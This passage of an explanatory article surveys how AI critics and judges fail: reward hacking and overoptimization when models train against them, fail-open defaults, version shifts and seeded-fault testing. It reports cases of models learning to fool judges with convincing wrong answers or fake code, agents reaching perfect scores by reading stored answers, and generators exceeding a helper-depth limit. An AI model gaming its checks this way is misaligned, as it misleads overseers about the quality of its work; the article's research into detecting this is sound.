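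Using the same model as writer and judge can't fully explain the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues suspect that it leads both to misread the scoring criteria in the same way, but a second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. The shared conversation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the shared weights, which fits the later finding that models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, a 2026 guide to designing agent loops, advises developers to separate the maker from the checker and to put a real test in every round.

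Redoing work can also harm qualities the critic does not score. In the same year, Pan, Jones and colleagues found in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that posts revised to attract more engagement also became more toxic.

In a more recent example, the loop revised the instructions of a system that finds defects in software projects, rather than a single answer. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that one revision raised the share of explanations the AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change the share of reported defects that were real. The new instructions had altered the wording of the explanations to suit the judge. A mistake like this spreads further than an inflated essay score because the instructions apply to every later case, although a person can at least read them and undo the change.

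The judge in that system was also less reliable than it appeared in its developers' first test. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), it agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples the developers used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

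## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the critic?

Training on the critic's scores changes the generator itself, unlike retrying or selecting answers, so the critic's mistakes can affect even answers that no critic checks.

### How training finds the critic's mistakes

A common version of the reinforcement learning described earlier is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each response in a group, written for the same prompt, gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it:

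(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the critic approves three responses out of eight, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Each approved response has an advantage of about 1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three approved responses is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the two right ones. Any habit that tends to go with approval becomes more common, so the next group contains more of it for the critic to reward. This can happen even if the generator has no information about the critic and no goal of fooling it.

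In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in an answer checker to see which ones would do lasting damage. They used it to train two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors, whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones, mostly just slowed the models down. So did a flaw that rejected correct answers written in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid the format and then kept improving.

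Wrong approvals that followed a pattern were worse. When the checker approved answers that were close but wrong, it was missing nearly 100% of wrong answers within about 50 training steps. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped well short of the performance reached with a correct checker.

Other flaws made the checker approve any answer that contained a particular word. With one word, the model added it and carried on calculating. With another, associated with programming, the model began writing pretend code and making up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% when the model was trained with a correct checker. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much extra reward the word brought. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked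 only half the time.

A critic's miss rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In one comparison, a checker that tolerated errors on both sides of the right answer caused a plateau, while a checker that tolerated errors on just one side caused a collapse, even though it made fewer mistakes. This is probably because the right answer remains the safest target when the leniency is symmetrical, but one-sided leniency rewards the model for shifting its answers to that side.

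Models also learn to exploit flaws in a critic that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve certain empty phrases. A model trained against it came to use one such phrase in over 94% of its outputs. In another study, training against a critic that scored individual reasoning steps raised the scores it gave, but 43% of the increase vanished when the researchers reworded the responses. The model had learned partly to reason and partly to write in a style that the critic scored highly.

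### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it stands for levels off or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller critics to predict its choices. They then optimised a generator against one of the small critics and measured true quality with the large model.

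They also measured how far optimisation had moved the generator, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new generator's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new generator is to write each answer than the original was. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its square root is called *d*. For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a *d* of about 2.4.

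Two formulas fitted the results:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* selection,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

*R* is the gain in true quality over the original generator. The constant *α* describes how quickly quality improves with distance, and *β* describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Their values depend on the critic and differ between the two methods. The second formula does not hold very close to *d* = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

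Both curves rise, peak and fall. With best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The small critic's score keeps rising past the peak, so an operator who watches only that score sees no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

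Random noise in the critic can't explain the fall. Suppose the critic's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking answers with higher scores then raises both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances, so quality never falls. If the variances are equal, half of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the critic learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training examples, a critic may have learned to favor length, and the generator then keeps making its answers longer. This fits the later experiments with planted flaws, where systematic wrong approvals caused the lasting damage.

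Larger critics had a smaller *β*, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve quality at any given distance. Retraining the critic on fresh judgments between *k* rounds should add *βd* log *k* to the final quality, but Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

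The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

How far it is worth pushing depends on how much the critic has learned. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the gain in a simplified model can be no larger than

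*σ* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *σ* is the spread of true quality among answers, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the critic and *p* reflects how well those comparisons carry over to new prompts. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data adds at most 2.3 to the logarithm, which is about the KL cost of choosing from ten times as many answers. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best quality achieved followed the predicted square root of log *M* closely, although for the smallest critic a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

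### Wrong answers that become more convincing

In these experiments the critic was useful at first. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a case in which quality never improved. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was trained on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems mentioned earlier. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself, without seeing the correct answer. It then trained on pairs in which it had approved one answer and rejected the other. After two rounds, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems, using the known answers as a held-out check.

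The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In a control run that used the same training method but based rewards on the true answers, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's approval rate wasn't inflated. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's reward, not the training method.

Zhou gave the wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original model, which missed 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after it. The frozen copy could not have become more lenient, so the answers had changed in a way that suited the judge, which is critic capture. The wrong answers that passed contained arithmetic mistakes but were shorter than before and neatly set out, and they didn't rely on formatting tricks.

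Critics that had played no part in the training also approved more of the wrong answers. These are the results of one run:

| Critic | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | One minus both error rates, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator's own model | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
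| Panel of the first three, all of which must approve | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Over three runs, the strict panel's miss rate after training averaged 65%. Shared mistakes explain only part of the panel's failure. If its members had erred independently, it would still have approved about 47% of the wrong answers in the run above, because each member missed so many on its own. Even before training, the panel approved 44% of wrong answers.

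Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward made the problem worse. The panel approved 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and a larger model that had no part in the reward missed 85% of them, up from 56%. Accuracy again did not change.

For an operator who uses the judge to decide which answers to accept, training did less harm than the 74-point gap between approval and accuracy suggests. The share of approved answers that were wrong rose from about 72% before training to about 78% afterwards. The judge was nearly useless to begin with, and training mainly removed its remaining ability to reject bad work.

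Zhou also states a limit on the gap. In the notation used earlier, with *A* for the acceptance rate and *g* for the share of good answers,

*A* − *g* = (1 − *g*)*m* − *gr* ≤ 1 − *g*.

For any critic, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus accuracy, because the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%. With accuracy at 21%, the gap reached 74 of a possible 79 points. When the model could reason at length before answering, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was 9 of a possible 16 points. Even then, the judge approved 54% of the wrong answers, so a small gap doesn't show that a critic is good at catching errors.

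### Making the critic answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if uncertain, helped little, and the judge still missed 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, the miss rate fell to 1.2%, even though the generator's answer was visible throughout. This test covered only about a hundred wrong answers, but a drop that large can't be due to chance. On the full set of problems, a judge that solved each one without seeing the generator's answer also missed about 1% of the wrong answers, and it approved 97% of the correct ones.

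A critic that works independently and approves only answers identical to its own can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its miss rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when it worked them out, so its miss rate would be at most 7%. The judge that was only told to check for itself missed 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it was not checking independently.

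The fix depends on a critic that can do the task. In this experiment, the generator's accuracy was low because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning, but the same model, acting as critic, was skilled enough to judge the answers. In ordinary use, a critic that solves 93% of the problems could supply the answers itself. The benefit was smaller in programming, where a critic chose among 16 programs for each problem. When a critic with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between approval and success fell from 38 to 23 points. For a critic with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

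Using the verdict of a critic that solved each problem itself as the training reward prevented the inflation. Across three runs, this critic approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward stopped the generator from learning to mislead the critic, but the generator's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The main results come from small models, easy mathematics and an artificial restriction on reasoning. Results also varied between runs when Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B as the generator. Approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of the five runs, and the other two showed no inflation. But accuracy is also low without such a restriction when a model attempts tasks near the limit of its ability. With no restriction on reasoning and no training against the judge, a small model solved 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and its approval rate for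 its own programs was about 27 percentage points higher.

### Does a better critic limit the damage?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) replaced self-judging with separate critics that did not change during training. Wang trained two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of mathematics problems against various critics, in 12 generator-critic pairings. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems rose by no more than four points in any pairing and fell sharply in several.

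The smaller generator started with an accuracy of 33%. In the table, skill is the probability that the critic scored a correct answer above a wrong one before training:

| Critic | Skill | Miss rate before | Miss rate late in training | Acceptance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
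| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% |

In the first row, the gap between approval and accuracy reached 98 points. Zhou suggests estimating the largest possible gap from accuracy before training, which would have given 67 points. That estimate fails if training makes the generator worse, so a developer can't rely on good initial accuracy to limit the gap.

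The approved mistakes were often ordinary. In one case, the generator had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It set out every step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest critic approved the answer.

Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers. The larger generator's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the critics caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller generator's accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Since true answers didn't clearly help the smaller generator, its lack of improvement under the critics isn't evidence against them, but the falls to 2% and 9% are, because nothing similar happened with true answers.

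Accuracy on the training problems could have misled a developer here. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, and with the smaller generator it went from about 22% to as much as 47%. But models choose their words partly at random during training, while the held-out test used the most likely words. In the four pairings that Wang checked, training had mostly made the randomly sampled answers more like the answers built from the most likely words, which had not measurably improved. The model had not learned to solve more problems, though a product that also picks words at random would benefit from the change.

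The experiment's main question was whether the damage depends on the critic's skill or on how far its ability exceeds the generator's. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic was weaker than the generator, and weakening it further sped up the exploitation. Either the wider gap or the critic's lower skill could explain this.

To separate the effect of a critic's skill from that of its gap over the generator, Wang compared pairings chosen in advance. The gap was wider between the 3-billion-parameter critic and the 0.5-billion generator than between the 7-billion critic and the 1.5-billion generator. The 3-billion critic was still fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap provided protection. Across all 12 pairings, more skilled critics also ended up less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14).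 The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero.

This favours the critic's own skill as the explanation, but not decisively. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not show that the two correlations really differ. Only one critic was smaller than its generator, and it was about as good at the problems as the generator, so the experiment provides little evidence about a weak critic supervising a much stronger model. A separate blind test of whether measurements taken before training could predict the damage was inconclusive.

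A critic's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will keep catching wrong answers, either. Within each model family, the larger critic did better, but OLMo-2 7B ended up missing nearly twice as many wrong answers as Qwen2.5 7B, a critic of the same size.

### Critics that reason before scoring

Wang's critics answered yes or no without writing out their reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning first makes a critic safer to train against. The tasks were general requests with no single right answer, such as writing an essay. As in the work of Gao and colleagues, a larger model, here OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, stood in for true quality. Smaller critics learned to predict its 0-to-9 scores, some directly and others after imitating its written reasoning.

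Generators trained against the critics without reasoning followed the overoptimization curve. The scores the critics gave rose to nearly 9, while the scores the larger model gave rose and then fell. Bigger critics delayed the fall and raised the peak, but they didn't prevent the fall. Neither did a KL divergence penalty or giving the critic a list of criteria for each request.

With reasoning critics, the larger model's scores also kept rising, but the top-scoring generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to mislead the judge instead of carrying out the request. The researchers found this in more than 100 examples they inspected. The larger model still gave such outputs high scores when its instructions included additional warnings.

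The same outputs also misled the judge in another company's benchmark setup. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this small generator scored 89.6%, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. The other two generators scored lower.

Agreement with the larger model on a fixed set of answers did not predict which critic would produce a generator that fooled that model. A 14-billion-parameter critic without reasoning scored slightly higher than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only the reasoning critic produced such a generator. The reasoning critics had learned by imitating the larger model, so they may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. In support of this, critics that learned to reason without imitating it led to ordinary overoptimization, in which the generator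 scored high with the critic and low with the larger model.

The result also casts doubt on how researchers measure overoptimization. Liu and colleagues used the larger model only to train the critics and check the results. Its scores stopped being a valid measure of quality even though the generator never trained on them directly. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used similar stand-ins for true quality. Their curves show how far a small critic's scores depart from a larger one's, and true quality could fall sooner if both make the same mistake.

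Even a reliable measure of a critic's accuracy may not show how useful the critic is for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, with a critic judging each answer against a list of criteria. With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, scores out of ten were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts, but the models trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that finer scores produce fewer ties. If every response in a group gets the same reward, that group gives GRPO no training signal. Most of the differences were small, and another AI model graded the final answers, so the same caution applies.

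### When training against a critic works

Training can succeed with a critic that makes many mistakes, provided the mistakes follow no pattern the generator can learn. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But this tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

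Some systematic mistakes also do little harm. In another study in the survey, incomplete programming tests gave the model credit for wrong programs, which raised the reward during training by about eight points without noticeably affecting accuracy on held-out problems.

A strict critic is generally safer than a lenient one, because rejecting good work slows training but doesn't teach the generator to produce bad work. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the reward came from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The share of correct answers that Lean confirmed varied widely between settings, but final accuracy was always about 72%. The researchers credit this to how rarely Lean approved a wrong answer.

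However, Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it approved were wrong. Proofs in ordinary language need a critic model. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes such proofs, and its developers had another model check the faults the critic reported.

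The effect of training also depends on how many of the approved answers are wrong at the start. Moya and colleagues simulated training with a critic that never rejected correct answers. When 10% of the answers it approved were initially wrong, training made the generator more accurate. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. These percentages apply only to their simulation, but they show why the same method can improve one generator and make another less accurate.

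If the generator has already begun to exploit the critic, more information about correctness can reverse this. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, using a checker that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer that the checker would approve. After ordinary training, the checker approved 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

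They then revealed the true verdict on a random quarter of the approved answers. The software used the wrong ones to identify which changes to the model made such mistakes more likely, then adjusted the training to oppose those changes without slowing the rise in approvals. Accuracy reached 95.2%, close to the 97.2% reached when every approved answer was checked. The task was easy and had one obvious loophole, so checking a quarter may not be enough for tasks with many kinds of mistake, some of them rare.

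*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* instead uses a second model to criticise the answer. The first model replies, and the judge decides after reading both. This can alert the judge to a mistake without anyone supplying the correct answer, but the judge still has to recognise which side is right.

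## How can a critic stop working without anyone noticing?

Sometimes a critic returns no usable verdict because the request times out, the provider's server reports an error, or the reply breaks off before the verdict. The software still has to do something with the work, and many programs use a default verdict. If they store the default as an ordinary verdict, the records show a completed review even though the critic never gave a verdict.

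### Approving or rejecting by default

A check fails open if it lets work through when it breaks down. Microsoft's Azure content filter works this way. According to its documentation, a user's request completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response has the same success code as a filtered one, and only an error message inside it shows that the filter didn't run. A program that doesn't look for this message will treat the text as checked.

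Missing verdicts can be common. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had two models compare pairs of answers. The software found a verdict in nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies but found none in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Those replies had hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, probably because the model was stuck repeating itself. Ayyagari had given Gemini an unusually small allowance for reasoning, so normal settings might avoid the problem.

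Suppose the same share of verdicts went missing from the sharp critic described earlier, regardless of the quality of the work:

| | All verdicts returned | 24% missing, counted as approvals | 24% missing, counted as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 94.4% | 95.7% | 71.7% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 32% | 8% |
| False-rejection rate | 2% | 2% | 26% |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

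Failing open triples the miss rate but raises the acceptance rate by only 1.3 points, which most operators would attribute to chance. Failing closed lowers the acceptance rate by 23 points, and somebody would probably investigate. In a pipeline that rejects nearly everything, failing closed goes unnoticed instead. If a share *u* of verdicts is missing, either default multiplies the rubber-stamping score, 1 − *r* − *m*, by 1 − *u*.

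Some programs keep the previous verdict instead. In the debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software did this whenever it couldn't read a reply after the first round. Measured accuracy rose by up to 32 points, and an unknown part of that gain may come from the defaults.

Leaving out missing verdicts isn't safe either, because they may be concentrated in certain kinds of work. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), a large Qwen model almost always gave readable verdicts, but often failed when it had to reason step by step in Greek. Some critics also returned correctly formatted but empty replies. In Ayyagari's test, most comparisons kept at least nine of their ten verdicts even though 24% of calls failed, so the failures must have been concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Retries of those comparisons would often have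 failed too.

A gate can hold back unreviewed work without recording it as rejected. According to OpenAI, Codex Auto-review reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests how much a critic's verdict depends on the wording of the request. It records verdicts, refusals and unreadable replies separately.

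With such records, an operator can report how much is unknown. If a critic approves 717 of 1,000 outputs, rejects 43 and returns nothing for 240, a complete review would have approved between 71.7% and 95.7%. Setting a limit on missing verdicts also helps. Ayyagari later made the critics put their verdict in a fixed field, which nearly eliminated the failures, and set the experiment to stop if more than 1% of replies were unreadable. Such checking is practical on a large scale. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a program to re-read all 486,620 of its critic's replies and found that fewer than 0.01% had needed the fallback reader.

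### A panel that could not approve anything

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe a critic that failed closed in a system where rejections were normal. The three Berkeley researchers built the system to search for a proof that would settle an open problem about error-correcting codes. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find the largest fraction the adversary can erase without preventing the message from getting through. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3. Most of the relevant mathematics does not exist in a form that a proof-checking program can read, so the system relied on critic models.

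The researchers ran it three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in turn as the generator, for a total of 186 hours and $5,694. When an attempt claimed to solve the problem, all three models reviewed it, and all three had to approve. The software stored errors and unreadable replies as non-approvals. Twelve attempts got this far, ten by Gemini and two by Claude:

| Critic | Approved | Rejected | No verdict |
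|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Claude's verdict was missing from 10 of the 12 reviews, eight times because its reply was unreadable and twice because of a server error. Those 10 reviews could not end in unanimous approval, however good the proof. The runs still finished normally, and the stored results looked the same as unanimous rejections.

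The fault changed no decision in these runs, because the GPT critic rejected every attempt. But it would have blocked even a correct proof in those ten reviews. Much lower failure rates also matter when approval must be unanimous. If each of three critics independently failed 5% of the time, about one attempt in seven could not pass. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstention separately from rejection and alerting the operator as soon as any critic abstains.

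The three attempts that the Gemini critic approved all claimed the answer was 2/3. If Gemini had been the only critic, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. In at least one of these cases, the GPT critic's rejection was the only real one, since Claude returned only two verdicts in all. No expert checked the three attempts, so they have not been shown to be wrong. Gemini wrote at least one of them, and Xu and colleagues can't say whether the benefit came from using a different model, getting another opinion or avoiding self-review.

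The researchers have not fully diagnosed the missing verdicts either. The length of Claude's replies did not suggest that it had hit a length limit, and they suspect the software that reads replies in a fixed format. Such a format solved Ayyagari's problem but may have caused this one, so developers need to test it with each critic. Twelve reviews on one problem are too few to estimate how often such failures happen elsewhere.

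Another safeguard in the system also failed with no warning in the output. This limit was supposed to stop generators from starting helpers more than five levels deep. It worked with GPT, but Claude reached level 8 and Gemini reached level 108.

### Critiques stored as facts

The Berkeley system also kept a library of lemmas, intermediate results that later attempts could use. A model extracted statements that came with a proof, from both the proof attempts and the critics' reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from critiques of rejected arguments.

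A statement can be correct in a critique but misleading outside it. One critic pointed out that balancing two quantities in a proof gave 4/9, not 5/8 as the proof stated. The critic's arithmetic was right, but the quantities came from an argument it was rejecting. The library stored the correction as a standalone result, without noting where it came from.

Generators received these lemmas. Of the library's 1,469 answers to their questions, 174 cited at least one lemma taken from a critique. Nearly all of those answers went to the GPT run, which had produced no critiques of its own but shared the library with the other runs. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this made the later attempts worse, which would require running the system again without these lemmas. The 24 out of 93 is not an error rate, since some of the statements were true but trivial. The other 69 lemmas had not been approved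 either, and 25 of them came from attempts that never reached the critics.

The simplest fix is to stop extracting statements from critiques, but that would discard any useful mathematics they contain. Xu and colleagues also suggest labelling each statement with the argument it helped to refute, and showing that label whenever a generator retrieves the statement. The system already stored the links between attempts and reviews but never used them this way.

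### When an optimiser learns from a default

A default can do more damage when another program uses the results to decide what to change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which one model rewrote a critic's instructions to bring the critic's 1-to-5 ratings of software projects closer to reference ratings.

In an early version, the optimiser replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The critic then wrote ordinary prose without ratings, and the software, unable to parse the replies, silently recorded a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original critic's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the placeholder as the best version. Only a human audit caught the failure. If the software had counted unreadable ratings as missing, the placeholder would have had no score.

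A default also caused the wrong reference label in the same paper. In another part of the project, a program imported human reviewers' decisions about contract clauses. If it didn't find a certain piece of text, it recorded that the clause broke no rule, even when the reviewer had commented otherwise. One contract lacked required tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. An AI agent correctly reported the omission, and the critic, following the label, marked this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

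The paper's remedy is PROCTOR, a system in which fixed rules can overrule a model's approval. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of the three can apply the change. Before the Teacher grades a draft, ordinary software runs several checks, including whether the new instructions still specify the same output format. A rejection at this stage is final. If the draft passes both reviews, a coordinating agent applies it, reruns the test cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

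PROCTOR also hides some cases from the models that write changes, and includes cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. This idea came from an accident in which agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including a faulty one with no sensible answer, by reading stored answers. Without access to the stored answers, the score was 68.1%.

Over about 50 rounds, the checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so rerunning the tests was clearly worthwhile. Some of the other seven are less convincing as evidence for the checks. Two drafts broke a limit of one new example, but the optimiser's instructions had allowed three. The total also includes the placeholder incident, although according to another part of the paper, that change had passed the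 automatic selection and a person caught it.

These checks offer little protection against wrong reference labels. Deleting the tax rules would have passed the final test, because that test measures the pass rate against those labels. Hidden cases from the same import program could contain the same error. A safer import program would have left the label blank when the text it needed was missing, and someone could then have read the reviewer's comment.

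### Replacing the critic

A critic can also change while every reply remains readable. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the critic, moving to larger Qwen3 models or newer releases of MiniMax's model. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with Qwen3 raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, and by a smaller amount on one other dataset. No other step in either series produced a clear improvement. The MiniMax upgrades changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and no critic was best on every dataset.

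A critic can change much more than its average accuracy or leniency shows. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Mistral Small gave a single score to 93% of 300 proposals. A check for missing verdicts would have found nothing wrong, since every reply was readable and each explanation fitted its proposal. The model could still list defects about as well as before, but its scores no longer reflected them. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same upgrade did not cause this collapse on code reviews.

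If a pipeline had used these scores to select the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection would have changed after the upgrade. Much of that was noise, because running the same version twice also changes the selection. The upgrade itself accounted for 14 percentage points. The new Qwen model was more lenient throughout, so adjusting its scores could correct the average. The new Gemma model was harsher on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment can correct its scores.

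Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls before switching critics, using examples of known quality from the critic's own field. If the scores have bunched together, the operator should not use the new critic. If the ranking has changed, the operator should rescore the work or keep the old critic. If only the overall level has shifted, recalibration may be enough. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so their later test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is more informative. The rule correctly detected that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but the test examples understated the effect. The two versions placed 12.5% of the test examples on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the larger set. Recalibration reduced the 33% to 19%.

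Fixing a critic's exact version, known as pinning, prevents unplanned upgrades but doesn't make every verdict repeatable. Ayyagari found that two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons in one benchmark, even with the version fixed and deliberate randomness turned off. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 0.13%. An operator should therefore run the old version twice on the same saved work before attributing a difference in verdicts to the new version.

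The log should include the prompt and output format as well as the model version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a critic using the same scoring guide throughout matched the reference rating for 23 of 54 software projects when it gave the score before its reasons, and for 28 when it gave its reasons first.

Some providers don't let users pin a model version. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered dated versions of the models it used, but Anthropic and Google did not, so those critics could change without notice. Rescoring a fixed set of work can reveal such a change. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), every critic scored the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection. One critic failed on all 12 because its provider had withdrawn access to the model during the study. Pinning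 would not have prevented that, so an operator needs to save a critic's verdicts while the critic is still available.

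## How can a failing critic be detected?

Good logs can reveal when a critic returns no verdict or an unreadable one. But if a critic runs normally and approves bad work, the logs contain only ordinary approvals. To detect that failure, an operator usually needs a way to know which work is wrong without relying on the critic.

### Planting known faults

An operator can test a critic with seeded errors, which are known faults placed in the critic's queue. The operator takes a correct piece of real work, adds a fault, confirms that the fault is real and submits the work by the usual route. After the verdict, the operator withdraws the work so that it can't reach users. The share of seeded errors that the critic approves is an estimate of its miss rate. Anthropic tested people in the same way when it swapped dangerous commands into permission requests.

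A critic with miss rate *m* catches all of *n* seeds with probability

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

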